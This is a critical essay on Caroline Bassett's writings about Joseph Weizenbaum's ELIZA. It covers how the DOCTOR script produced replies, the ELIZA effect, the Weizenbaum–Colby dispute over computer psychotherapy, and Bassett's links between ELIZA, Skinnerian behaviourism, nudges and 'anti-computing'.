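# Caroline Bassett on Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA and the computational therapeutic

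## ELIZA and Joseph Weizenbaum's turn against computing, 1964 to 1976

Caroline Bassett is professor of digital humanities at the University of Cambridge. In her 2019 article, "The computational therapeutic", she argues that ELIZA, a conversation program from the 1960s, matters today because its maker presented it as a therapist. She links it to the automated systems that now adjust how people behave. In her 2021 chapter in the book *Anti-Computing*, she returns to ELIZA and finds something more hopeful in it.

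Joseph Weizenbaum, the programmer who created ELIZA, left Nazi Germany as a boy and worked at General Electric before moving to computing research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He began work on ELIZA in 1964 and published an account of it in January 1966. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, an attack on the ambitions of his own field. He said that watching people use ELIZA had started him toward this criticism.

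A user of ELIZA sat at an electric typewriter connected to a shared mainframe, typed a sentence and read the reply on the same sheet of paper. The program could not converse until someone loaded a script, a separate file of keywords and rules. The famous script, DOCTOR, made ELIZA answer like a Rogerian therapist. In Rogerian therapy, the person-centred method of the American psychologist Carl Rogers, the therapist listens and reflects the client's words back without giving direction.

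### How ELIZA produced a reply

Weizenbaum (1966) wrote in *ELIZA* that programs dazzle people until someone explains them, and then the observer thinks "I could have written that". He wanted people to see his own program this way, so the paper gives the whole procedure and prints the full DOCTOR script in an appendix.

ELIZA read a sentence from left to right and looked up each word in the script's list of keywords. The largest list Weizenbaum had tried by then held about 50. If a sentence contained several keywords, the one with the highest rank won, and the others waited in a stack in case the winner's rules led nowhere. His example is "I know everybody laughed at me". "I" comes first, and a program that stopped there would just hand the sentence back. But people who talk about everybody usually have somebody in mind, so the script ranks "everybody" above "I", and the reply asks who. (The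 top rank in DOCTOR, 50, goes to "computer" and "machine". The first reply on their list is DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU.)

Each keyword had decomposition rules, which cut the sentence into numbered parts. Each decomposition rule had its own reassembly rules, which built a reply out of those parts. A 0 in a decomposition rule stands for any number of words, and a number in a reassembly rule calls for the part with that number. Weizenbaum explained the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". Under the DOCTOR script, ELIZA would handle it like this:

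1. The scan finds "you", a keyword, and replaces it with "I". It also replaces "me" with "you". The other four words are not in the list. The text is now "It seems that I hate you".
2. ELIZA tries the decomposition rules for "you" in order. The first, (0 I REMIND YOU OF 0), fails, and so does the second, (0 I ARE 0). The third, (0 I 0 YOU), fits. It yields four parts: "It seems that", "I", "hate" and "you".
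3. Seven reassembly rules belong to that pattern. The first is (WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU). ELIZA drops part 3 into the gap and prints WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU.
4. A counter moves on by one, so the next sentence with this shape gets the second rule, and no wording comes back until all seven have had a turn.

The main text of the paper gives a simpler version, in which the pronouns change at the end and the reply is "What makes you think I hate you". That wording is third on the script's list. In both versions, the word "hate" is copied into the reply but has no effect on which reply is chosen, so "It seems that you paint me" would get WHY DO YOU THINK I PAINT YOU.

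ELIZA could also bring up something the user had said much earlier. In the conversation that opens the paper, a young woman types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA discards "Well" at the comma, swaps the pronouns and prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. Because "my" was the top keyword, it also makes a second sentence from the same words and stores it. Many lines later, after some talk about her father, she types "Bullies." This contains no keyword, so ELIZA prints the stored sentence, which asks whether this is connected with her boyfriend's having made her come. The question reads like a therapist's insight linking her father, bullies and her boyfriend. When ELIZA had no stored sentence to use, it fell back on remarks such as PLEASE GO ON.

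### Why a therapist

Because the program had no knowledge of the world, Weizenbaum modelled its conversation on the psychiatric interview, one of the few kinds of two-person conversation in which one side can act as if they know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume the request has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. This also saved the script writer from having to include facts about boats or anything else.

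Rogerian reflection also suited the machine because a program can copy its outward form. A therapist reflecting what a client has said will often repeat the client's words with the pronouns switched, which is easy to program. The therapist does this after listening and choosing what to reflect, while ELIZA reproduced only the wording.

People who felt that ELIZA understood them were crediting it with background knowledge and insight, which the paper calls the speaker's own contribution to the conversation. Later writers named this tendency the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, quoted in Gruber (2026), described it in 1995 as a readiness to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". Weizenbaum had already warned in 1966 that "a certain danger lurks there", because people were beginning to make important decisions based on computer output,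 and an illusion of sound judgment might be as easy to create as an illusion of understanding.

### What the program was for

Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum, usually credited with writing the first chatbot, never meant to write one. He built ELIZA, Shrager argues, as a research platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine prints. The evidence for this is decent. In the subtitle of his ELIZA paper, Weizenbaum calls it a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. In the discussion he lists experiments on how to write a script that keeps users believing in a human partner, how to weaken the illusion by degrees, and what changes if users know from the start that they face a machine. He also left an unpublished outline for a second paper, on how people come to feel understood when the other side has understood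 only a fragment of what they said. In 1962 he had published a short piece on a board-game program, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", in which he complained that people who wrote such programs were out to fool others.

Some evidence counts against the platform reading. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that the only serious scripts that existed were the therapist ones, and he later let the historian Pamela McCorduck describe ELIZA as a simulation or caricature of a therapist. He also never ran the experiments. Shrager presents the platform reading as a hypothesis, which seems right.

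Archival work has since shown that there was much more to ELIZA than DOCTOR. In 2021 Shrager and an MIT archivist, Myles Crowley, opened a box of Weizenbaum's papers and found a printout of the 411-line source code, which nobody had seen for about fifty years. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, typed it in, wrote the few missing functions and ran it on an emulated IBM 7094, the machine Weizenbaum had used. On 21 December 2024 it held a conversation again, with 96 percent of the original code unchanged. It reproduces the published dialogue except in two places, and it crashes if the user types a number. This version is older than the one in Weizenbaum's paper and lacks the stack of keywords. However, a user who types a plus sign gets the reply PLEASE INSTRUCT ME and can rewrite the rules in the middle of a conversation, a feature that Weizenbaum's paper mentions only in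 passing.

In *Inventing ELIZA*, the same group of researchers (Ciston, Berry and colleagues, 2026) trace the program's development from 1965 to 1968. In a post about the book, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five major versions. The later ones could run several scripts at once, and teachers at MIT and Harvard used them. One script, ARITHM, tutored mathematics, and another, SPACKS, discussed a poet's work on Belsen. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital had one called YAPYAP, and another script parodied Nixon. The code of those later versions is still missing.

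Most of these other scripts seem to date from 1967 and after, so they are better evidence of what ELIZA became than of what Weizenbaum had in mind in 1964. The distinction may not matter much for Bassett's argument, because the public encountered ELIZA as a therapist.

Soon after Weizenbaum's paper on ELIZA came out, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote his own version in the language Lisp, working only from the published description. His firm helped build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and his copy spread over that network to university laboratories. Weizenbaum's own program ran on a machine that was not connected to it. In 1977, the year the first mass-market personal computers went on sale, the magazine *Creative Computing* printed Shrager's version in BASIC, which was short enough to type in at home. Both copies played the therapist,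 and hundreds of imitations followed. For decades people believed that Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in Lisp. *Eliza, Part 1* (2011), a post on the history of computer games, first gave the language as Lisp and was later corrected.

That post also objects to the word "typical", which Weizenbaum used for his sample conversation, on the grounds that any long session eventually produces a reply that reveals the program's limits. The archive partly supports this objection. Marino and Berry (2024), in *Reading ELIZA*, found that Weizenbaum had submitted two dialogues with the article, one of them rather dull, and that the famous one carries edits in his handwriting. They think he used the transcript to tune the script until the replies improved, rather than making the conversation up. That is plausible, since the restored program can produce nearly the whole exchange, but it means readers in 1966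 saw ELIZA performing much better than usual.

### Three reactions

In the introduction to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalls three reactions to DOCTOR that shocked him. One was that some practising psychiatrists, whose profession he had parodied, thought the program could grow into a nearly automatic form of psychotherapy. Weizenbaum had assumed that nobody can help another person with an emotional problem without sharing, to some degree, in that person's experience of it, but these psychiatrists apparently saw their own work as a technique that a machine could carry out.

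Users also quickly became attached to ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations overnight so that he could read them, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts.

The third reaction was the belief that ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum had argued close to the opposite in his 1966 paper. He proposed testing understanding by whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, and he pointed out that ELIZA throws away nearly all of its input.

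These stories are anecdotes, and Ranisch and Meier (2026) note in *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy*, a commentary in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, that Weizenbaum never soundly tested ELIZA's effect on patients. He nevertheless concluded that short exposure to a simple program could bring on "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The secretary's story doesn't support that conclusion. She wanted privacy from Weizenbaum, but a person may want the same privacy to write a diary, so her request doesn't show that she thought ELIZA was listening. The complaints about spying can be read the same way. A remark in the 1966 paper that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human comes closer to supporting his conclusion, but he doesn't say how many subjects there were or what anyone had told them beforehand.

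### The argument of *Computer Power and Human Reason*

By 1976 Weizenbaum had turned from ELIZA to its audience, asking why people were so ready to see themselves as machines. He blamed an older habit of treating human reason as nothing more than formal logic, a mistake he called the rationality-logicality equation. He thought the equation did moral damage. If reasoning is only logic, then a quarrel between people is an error that better calculation could remove, and nobody has to admit that human values sometimes do conflict.

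Weizenbaum's first argument against the equation was that formalisation always leaves something out. A computer can work on a problem only after somebody has stated it in formal terms, and that person keeps the features that seem important and drops the rest. This does no harm in many engineering problems, but Weizenbaum thought it did a great deal of harm when applied to language. He discussed the work of Roger Schank, a researcher at Yale who represented the meanings of sentences as structures of basic concepts. Weizenbaum accepted that such a structure might capture an invitation to dinner, but he could not see how it would capture a shy young man's longing for love when that is what the invitation means.

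Weizenbaum also argued that people know some things because they have human bodies, and others only because other human beings have treated them as human. He describes standing with his wife over their sleeping children, each knowing what the other meant without speaking. He granted that computers might one day have an intelligence of their own, but thought it would be alien, because nothing without a human life could "confront genuine human problems in human terms". *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026) takes this line as its epigraph.

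The conclusion Weizenbaum cared about most was that some tasks should stay with people whatever computers can do. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him as saying that "a line dividing human and machine intelligence must be drawn". His reason was that even if a computer reached correct decisions in court or in a psychiatric clinic, as he conceded it might, it would reach them on grounds that no human being should accept. When John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum thought the question monstrous. He wanted to reserve for people any function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding and love", and he called computer psychotherapy immoral even though he had little doubt that it was feasible.

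Ranisch and Meier repeat a complaint the novelist Stanisław Lem made in 1980, that Weizenbaum confused what machines can reproduce with what it would be good for them to do. They add that aeroplanes carry people without flapping their wings. The complaint is strong if Weizenbaum's point about bodies and upbringing is a prediction that computers will do badly, but weaker if the point is about what a patient is owed. On this second reading, a program that says the right things still wrongs the patient, because respect has to come from someone able to give it. Weizenbaum needed the second reading for his moral conclusion, but he asserted it more than he argued for it.

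### The dispute with Kenneth Colby

Weizenbaum's main example of what had gone wrong was his former friend Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised him on the programming tools Weizenbaum later used to build ELIZA. According to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, Colby had worked in a big state mental hospital where patients saw a therapist at most once a month. In 1966, the year the ELIZA paper appeared, Colby and two colleagues published a report that opens with a claim Weizenbaum never wanted to make: "We have written a computer program which can conduct psychotherapeutic dialogue."

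Colby's group foresaw a single computer system treating "several hundred patients an hour", which they presented as help for understaffed hospitals. The human therapist would design and run the system, no longer limited to seeing one patient at a time. They admitted that the program was not ready for clinical use. They cared about whether talking to such a device could benefit a person with a mental disorder, and saw no need for the device to understand anybody. In 1999 Colby still said that a program only has to "deliver the requisite simulated conversational goods".

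When Weizenbaum's book appeared, Colby dismissed its position as "pseudo-moralizing". He argued that the need for care would always exceed the supply of therapists, and that it was immoral to hold back a tool that might help. This is a strong reply to anyone who compares the computer with a good therapist, since most of the patients Colby had in mind were not going to get one. Weizenbaum's answer about consequences was that patients might come to depend on the machine, but he didn't rest his case on it.

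Ranisch and Meier call Weizenbaum's position human exceptionalism and Colby's computational pragmatism. The two positions differ over what would count as evidence. Neither man had a trial to cite in 1976, but one in which patients got better would have gone a long way towards settling the matter for Colby, and one in which they got worse ought to have changed his mind. Neither result would have changed Weizenbaum's view that a machine should not replace a human therapist, even if it produced the medical outcome everyone wanted.

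Colby later disputed Weizenbaum's account of how they fell out, and developed a program that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Weizenbaum stayed at MIT. Marino and Berry found from his papers that his colleagues there came to treat him as a heretic.

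## Bassett's 2019 article: ELIZA as therapist and the return of behaviourism

Weizenbaum and Colby argued over whether a computer should ever do a therapist's work. Bassett thinks computers now do something like this work everywhere. The journal *AI and Society* published her article *The computational therapeutic* (2018) online in February 2018 and in print in December 2019, the date she uses when citing it. The University of Sussex, where she then worked, submitted it to the UK's 2021 assessment of university research.

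Bassett's subtitle calls ELIZA "a history of the present", a phrase the French philosopher Michel Foucault used in 1975 for his study of the prison. A historian working this way uses a past episode to make a present arrangement look less natural. Foucault studied the decades when European states began locking offenders up instead of hurting them in public, so that readers would stop seeing prison as the obvious punishment. Bassett is interested in a present arrangement in which machines manage people's behaviour. For example, hardly anyone finds it odd when a watch reminds its owner to stand up.

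She states the argument in the article's abstract and describes it again in the 2021 chapter, which belongs to her book *Anti-computing*. It goes roughly like this:

1. The way people received ELIZA drove Weizenbaum to attack what the public and experts believed about computers.
2. The root question for him was whether human thought is entirely computable. He thought it was not, and he feared that computer logic would act on social life as a "slow acting poison".
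3. Present-day worries about clever machines connect with these older ones, so his change of mind is worth revisiting.
4. ELIZA matters most today because Weizenbaum designated it a therapist.
5. People disagree about what therapy is for. Rogers wanted to free people to develop. Skinner wanted to change what they do by changing their surroundings.
6. Skinner's approach has come back in automated form, as nudges and related techniques that adjust people for their own good.
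7. ELIZA is therefore a precursor of the computational therapeutic, a condition in which computers routinely tend, correct and adjust people.

The hard part is getting from a program that handed people's words back to them to systems that change what they do.

### A role chosen for convenience

Weizenbaum always maintained that he had chosen the therapist's role "for convenience", as an aid to research on language. Bassett reports that he thought the label an unfortunate metaphor. Shrager argues that ELIZA was a research platform, which would also make the therapist close to incidental. Bassett gives Weizenbaum's intentions less weight than he did. Whatever he meant by it, she writes in the 2021 chapter, "he gave ELIZA to the world as a therapist", and people often took it as one. That is a fair reply in a history of the present, because what people made of the program is part of that history.

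A detail in the 1966 paper gives Bassett's argument more support. Weizenbaum reported that ELIZA performed best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. The therapist role may have been convenient, but it was hard to remove without spoiling the conversation, so it mattered to ELIZA in 1966. Bassett's claim that the role matters most today depends on the later machines.

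### Rogers against Skinner

Rogers thought that people get better in therapy because of a force already in them, self-actualisation, which he defined as "man's tendency to actualize himself, to become his potentialities". Suppose a client can't decide whether to leave her job. A Rogerian therapist won't advise her, and has no view about which choice would count as a success. The therapist aims to help her get a clearer idea of what she wants.

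Skinner rejected the idea of an inner self that a therapist could consult. He held that behaviour depends on genes and environment, and that anyone who wants to change it should arrange the environment so that the desired behaviour is rewarded. In the 1960s the psychologists Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin ran a ward on this principle at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. Patients earned tokens for behaviour the staff had decided in advance was good, such as dressing themselves or doing jobs on the ward, and exchanged them for small privileges.

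By 1971 Skinner was recommending the method for whole societies. *Time* summed up his book *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* as "we can no longer afford freedom". Bassett highlights his phrase "automatic goodness", which describes people behaving well because their surroundings lead them to, without struggling or earning much credit. Skinner quoted the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley, who said he would immediately agree to be turned into a sort of clock, wound up every morning, if it made him always think what is true and do what is right.

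Bassett writes that Rogers was horrified. If Skinner was right, the best therapy would consist of "the appropriate modulation of conditions", for groups as well as individuals. The word "modulation" has since become common among writers on media. In *Affective Transformations*, Bösel and Wiemer (2020) apply it to technologies that detect people's feelings and act on them.

Bassett also draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who attacked Skinner's book in *The New York Review of Books* in December 1971. Chomsky separated Skinner's speculations about human beings from his laboratory work on conditioning. In the laboratory, "reinforcement" has a definite meaning. An animal gets a food pellet when it presses a lever, and it then presses the lever more often. Chomsky argued that the word explained nothing once Skinner stretched it to cover why people read books or keep promises. He also complained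 that the theory would allow someone to call a smoothly run concentration camp a well-designed society. He thought the scientific case was slight and wanted to know why so many people took it seriously, much as Weizenbaum was puzzled by ELIZA's admirers.

Rogers has critics too, and Bassett's bibliography includes one of the sharpest criticisms, Leonard Geller's 1982 paper "The Failure of Self Actualization Theory". Geller argues, among other things, that Rogers treats the self as something a person has from birth and only needs to release, when selves form through language and dealings with other people. This makes it harder to use Rogers to criticise Skinner. If other people shape everybody, then outside influence can't be what is wrong with conditioning. Critics of conditioning need a different objection, and it seems a better one, about who does the shaping, for what purpose, and whether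 the person being shaped can see it and answer back.

### The date of ELIZA

Bassett writes in the abstract of her 2019 article that Weizenbaum developed ELIZA "in the 1970s", and in her 2021 chapter that he wrote the script in the early 1970s. Both dates are wrong, since Weizenbaum published the ELIZA paper in January 1966. David Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, treats ELIZA as a program of the 1960s.

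The slip matters because Bassett relies on the date. In the chapter she connects Weizenbaum's resistance to automatic therapy with fierce debates "at the time of ELIZA's launch", but her main example is *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, which Skinner published five years after the ELIZA paper.

The quarrel is much older than the book, which helps Bassett's argument. Rogers and Skinner (1956) debated each other in *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*, published in *Science* more than nine years before ELIZA appeared in print. Skinner had already imagined a community run on his principles in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). In the 1956 exchange he argued that parents, teachers, employers and governments control people all the time, so it is best to admit it and do it well. Rogers accepted that the behavioural sciences were gaining real power over conduct, but he asked who would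 hold that power, over whom, and for what purpose. He argued that science could not supply the purpose, because somebody has to choose it before the science can start.

The two men met again in June 1962 for a long public dialogue in Duluth, Minnesota. Bassett cites the recording under 1976, the year the tapes were published, and so places the debate "later", although it took place before Weizenbaum began ELIZA. In the transcript published as Integral Life's *Debate Analysis*, Rogers tells the audience that "a fresh breeze" is blowing through the culture, and mentions existentialism, Zen Buddhism and psychologists' growing interest in the self.

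These earlier debates partly support the connection. Rogers and Skinner were already well known as opponents when Weizenbaum gave ELIZA a Rogerian manner, so a reader who followed psychology could have recognised which side the program was imitating. There is no sign that Weizenbaum had that opposition in mind when he chose the role. He said he chose it because a therapist can acceptably show no knowledge of ordinary things such as boats.

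Weizenbaum himself criticised Skinner after the 1971 book. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) called a machine autonomous if it runs for long periods on an internal model of some part of the world, as a clock runs on a model of the planets' motion. He found it strange that people showed "virtually an idolatry of autonomy" towards computers just when Skinner, a respected Harvard professor, was questioning whether human beings had any. Later in the essay he criticised Herbert Simon, a senior computer scientist, who had written that a man "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple" and that most of the apparent complexity lies in his environment. Weizenbaum asked, "How does one insult a machine?", and objected that Simon's view leaves no room for a person with values of their own.

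This essay is the best evidence for putting Weizenbaum and Skinner in the same story, and it dates from the decade Bassett describes. But it connects Skinner with the criticism of computing that Weizenbaum was developing before his 1976 book, not with the making of ELIZA. Bassett cites it when she writes that Skinner had given therapists a mechanical conception of the human, but its passage on Skinner is about autonomy in general. ELIZA, a Rogerian program, dates from 1966, and Weizenbaum joined the argument about behaviourism six years later, so the two don't belong to a single moment in the 1970s, as Bassett has it.

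### From nudges to droning

In a note to the 2021 chapter, Bassett describes a line from ELIZA through Facebook prompts and behavioural economics to the hypernudge, "an increasingly automated affair". She writes only that anyone who draws this line and follows Weizenbaum "might see" in it a greater loss of self and a faster handover of social life to machine organisation.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the nudge famous with their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge steers people by changing how choices are presented, without forbidding anything. For example, many more new staff save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically, and anyone who objects can leave the plan by filling in a form.

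Nudging shares Skinner's practical advice to rearrange the surroundings and leave the person's reasons alone, but calling it behaviourism needs some care. Thaler and Sunstein took their psychology largely from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied the mental shortcuts people use when they judge and choose. Skinner wanted to do without explanations of that kind. The pension default also doesn't reinforce anything, and works mostly because people don't get round to the form.

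The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined "hypernudge" for nudges that software personalises and keeps updating from data about the person. A mild example is a navigation app that proposes a route and, when the driver ignores it, calculates another from the car's new position. A hypernudge changes after each refusal, unlike the pension form, which stays the same however often someone declines it. The philosopher John Danaher took up Yeung's idea in his work on "algocracy", his name for rule by algorithm. Part of the worry is that nobody may be able to account for a particular suggestion, whereas a patient on the token ward could at least argue with a nurse. Weizenbaum anticipated this in 1972 when he wrote that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'", a line Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*.

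Self-tracking devices come closer to Skinner's method. The HAPIfork, a fork from the 2010s, vibrates when its user eats too fast. The vibration immediately follows the behaviour it is meant to discourage, which is much closer to conditioning than a pension default is. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who studied the wearable gadgets of the period, argued that such products appeal to people's wish to manage their own lives and then take over much of the managing. Buyers are promised something like Rogers's fuller self, through a version of Skinner's method. In "The Perfected Self", a 2012 article in *The Atlantic* that Bassett lists among her references, the journalist David Freedman announced Skinner's comeback in weight-loss apps for smartphones, and mostly welcomed it.

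Bassett takes the last term, "droning", from the media scholar Mark Andrejevic. In his 2015 essay "The Droning of Experience", he used the military drone as a model for everyday devices, whose sensors are always on and feed software that interprets the data and triggers a response. For example, a phone can record that its owner has lingered near a shoe shop, and an advertisement for shoes appears that evening. The owner doesn't have to tell anyone anything, whereas ELIZA had nothing to work with until a user typed a sentence.

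These techniques are common, but how much they change people is less clear. *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, compares nudge experiments in academic journals with the full set of trials run by two large American nudge units. The average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the units' own records. These were mostly ordinary nudges such as reworded letters and emails, so a hypernudge that adjusts to each person might do better. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that pervasive techniques are powerful, and Chomsky's warning against mistaking Skinner's promises for results applies to Skinner's successors too.

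### In what sense a precursor?

A system that modulates someone's behaviour has to measure the behaviour, compare it with a target and change its signals when the two differ. The vibrating fork does this crudely, but ELIZA had no target for the user in its DOCTOR script and did not track how users were getting on. It did steer the conversation a little, because the ranking of keywords decided which of the user's words it repeated back, and a mention of a mother could prompt a request to hear more about the family. But it applied the same rules to everyone, however the conversation affected them. Bassett agrees about the program itself, writing in the 2021 chapter that ELIZA's programming was "not to modulate but to 'listen'".

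One could defend the link by arguing that listening and conditioning are not so different. Rogers came close to conceding this in 1956, when he wrote that a therapist also sets up conditions that the client has little say in, and predicts what will follow from them. He thought the difference lay in the result, a client who becomes more self-directing. Skinner answered that when a therapist gives up control, it passes to other forces in the client's world and never to a "self".

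Ten years later, in the same year as the ELIZA paper, the psychologist Charles Truax tested the point on recordings of a long and successful case that Rogers himself had treated. Truax found that Rogers's warmth and empathy varied with what the client said, and that most of the kinds of talk Rogers favoured became more common as therapy went on. A result from one client is weak evidence by itself, but it suggests that a good listener may condition people without meaning to. It also weakens the link to ELIZA, because in this respect Rogers was closer to the hypernudge than the program was. He responded differently to different kinds of talk, and the client changed, whereas ELIZA worked through its list of stock replies in order.

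Bassett claims in the abstract that ELIZA points towards "a form of human–machine relationship now pervasive". This is easier to defend than the claim that later programs inherited ELIZA's techniques. People put a machine in the place of someone who looks after them, and some psychiatrists were ready to leave it there. Later designers kept that role for the machine but mostly changed the method. Woebot, one of the programs described in *A Suite of Mobile Conversational Agents for Daily Stress Management (Popbots)*, takes users through lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy, which grew partly out of behaviour therapy. Unlike ELIZA, a machine therapist with a programme of exercises is designed to move its user towards a goal.

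Bassett's case would be stronger if it gave more weight to the complaints about Weizenbaum's plan to record people's conversations with ELIZA. ELIZA's first users thought it obvious that what they typed should be private, even from the machine's owner. A hypernudge can't work without the kind of records he planned to keep, and most people who own a phone now supply them all day.

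## Bassett's 2021 chapter and the objections to her readings

Bassett's 2019 article traces a line from ELIZA to later machines that adjust people. In her 2021 chapter, "Apostasy in the temple of technology", she focuses on the people who typed to ELIZA in its early years, and is more hopeful about what they were doing. The chapter is the sixth in a book about objections to computers, and its argument depends on what she means by the book's title.

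### Anti-computing

Bassett uses "anti-computing" for almost any kind of dissent from computers. Her examples in *Anti-computing* include campaigns against surveillance laws, the British print industry's disputes over electronic page make-up in the 1980s, and train passengers who prefer silence to electronic noise. She sorts the complaints into eight overlapping groups. These include fears that computers give states and companies too much control, that machines will take over human work, and that they will turn everything into numbers.

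People often divide such complaints into those about computers themselves and those about who controls them. Bassett thinks this division is false and rather convenient. It allows Mark Zuckerberg to blame culture for violence on his platforms, and governments that have encouraged racial hatred to blame the platforms.

Bassett argues that old complaints return because some of their causes persist. The machines and the politics have changed, but records are still digital and the economy is still capitalist. She borrows the phrase "cycles of salience" from the historian Valerie Traub to describe ideas that matter for a while, drop out of sight and later matter again. *Automation now and then* (Bassett and Roberts, 2019) describes a similar cycle in worries about automation in the 1950s, the 1960s and the present.

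People forget earlier objections to computing partly because they tie each complaint to a particular machine, and the machine goes out of date. In the 1990s professional photographers argued over whether Photoshop would destroy the photograph's value as evidence. Bassett sees the same worry in today's unease about deepfakes, though people seldom connect the two. Belief in progress is another reason. If more computing is bound to come, an objection can only delay it, and historians have little reason to record the objection. Mainstream histories of computing, Bassett told CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, concentrate on what people made. One forgotten case is a British league against computing in the 1960s, which claimed 4,000 members when the country had about 4,000 computers, according to *What does it means to be human in a technological world?*, an interview with Bassett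 in Cambridge Alumni Magazine.

The definition is probably too wide to support the claim about recurrence. With eight loose categories, almost any new complaint will resemble an old one, and Bassett admits that she didn't build them from systematic data. Single cases, such as that of the photographers, are more persuasive than the general pattern.

### Why "apostasy"

Apostasy means abandoning a faith, and the temple in Bassett's title is MIT. She argues that Weizenbaum's criticism carried weight because he worked there. He drew on Lewis Mumford, Hannah Arendt and others who had been criticising technological thinking for years, but he spoke as a computer scientist who had written the program that disturbed him. Mumford acknowledged that it sometimes matters when a member of the scientific establishment says what humanists have been "shouting about". Weizenbaum claimed no authority in philosophy,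 and said that he was trained only in computer science and was therefore "extremely poorly educated".

Weizenbaum compared himself with the chemist Michael Polanyi, who heard from the Soviet leader Nikolai Bukharin that science for its own sake would disappear under socialism. Polanyi meant to answer quickly but ended up changing the direction of his life's work. Much the same happened to Weizenbaum, who is now known more for his criticism of computing than for his programs.

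It is less clear that Weizenbaum ever had a belief in thinking machines to abandon. Simone Natale (2018) argues in *If software is narrative* that he built ELIZA to show that machine intelligence is an illusion. In a 1962 article on a board-game program, Weizenbaum had already proposed scoring such illusions by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on, so he did not believe the machine was thinking. ELIZA seems to have changed his opinion of the audience. He had expected the illusion to fade once he explained the trick, but for many people it didn't. "Apostasy" therefore describes his break with his colleagues better than it describes any loss of belief in thinking machines.

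### A program that invites stories

Bassett's argument starts from the observation that "ELIZA invites narrative," which Weizenbaum would have accepted. Nobody had designed the program to understand anything, but the replies in its DOCTOR script encouraged people to keep talking and to look at themselves, and they responded by talking about their lives.

Bassett takes evidence from Sherry Turkle, who studied how people at MIT related to computers. Turkle asked doctoral students there about ELIZA and concluded that discomfort with other people was part of its appeal. Bassett suggests another explanation, that the students were using ELIZA to develop their own thinking.

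She then treats the program and the user as a single unit, an "assemblage". The user makes sense of the program's prompts, and the exchange might produce "insight or growth" that no one would expect from the code or from Weizenbaum's theory. She could have illustrated this with the stored question about a boyfriend that ELIZA printed after "Bullies" in the conversation in his 1966 paper. If the question had made the young woman notice something that her boyfriend and her father had in common, the insight would have been hers, but she might not have had it without the program. No rule in the script connects boyfriends with bullies, and Weizenbaum's talk of delusion hardly allows for a user who learns something from an accident.

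Weizenbaum had argued that formal rules can't capture human life. Bassett thinks a machine that runs on formal rules but can help people tell the stories of their lives works against what computers are supposed to be. She wonders whether ELIZA was "a computer with anti-computational impulses", in which case Weizenbaum might have taken comfort from his program. She offers the idea "partly as a thought experiment", and at one point asks whether it is simply a fantasy.

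Bassett says openly that she is breaking with Weizenbaum here. He ended by calling for limits on where people use computers. She looks at what ELIZA did as a therapist instead of condemning it for helping machine thinking to spread, and she suggests that some of the resistance to computing can come from inside computing. She also thinks Weizenbaum was partly to blame. He called it perverse to suppose that anyone could program a computer to be an effective psychotherapist, but he had given ELIZA that role.

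Weizenbaum and Bassett disagree about human becoming as well as about limits. Weizenbaum thought people are always in a state of becoming, and that this depends on other human beings seeing them as human. ELIZA did not see its users this way. Bassett accepts that human becoming differs from anything that emerges in a machine, but she thinks the two together "might be something else again". Weizenbaum could answer that only the person in this partnership is becoming anything.

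### The hope and the warning

Both of Bassett's texts rely on the fact that Weizenbaum presented ELIZA as a therapist, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. The 2019 article treats ELIZA as a precursor of systems that adjust people, while the 2021 chapter separates it from those systems because a Rogerian therapist listens. Bassett calls the two texts parallel and says they are in dialogue. In the chapter, she refers readers to the article for the darker story but does not explain how one program can support both readings.

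They are compatible if later designers kept the therapist's role and dropped the Rogerian method. ELIZA would then be both an ancestor of the computational therapeutic and a reminder that it could have developed differently. This argument would suit Bassett's wider interest in how technologies might have turned out otherwise, but she doesn't make it.

### What Rogers would have said

Rogers's own account of therapy is the main problem for the chapter. In a 1957 paper, he listed the conditions he thought therapy needs to work. The therapist has to be genuine, accept the client unconditionally, and understand the client's experience from the inside. The client also has to perceive this acceptance and understanding, at least slightly. ELIZA could only imitate this last condition, in users who felt understood when nobody understood them. Rogers later complained that people had reduced his approach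 to repeating the client's last words. This caricature shocked him so much that for some years he said almost nothing about empathic listening.

Bassett quotes Rogers on self-actualisation, which he saw as the aim of therapy, from an essay about creativity. She leaves out the conditions he thought made therapy work. It is fair to call ELIZA's conversational style Rogerian, but that gives no reason to expect its users to benefit as Rogers's clients did.

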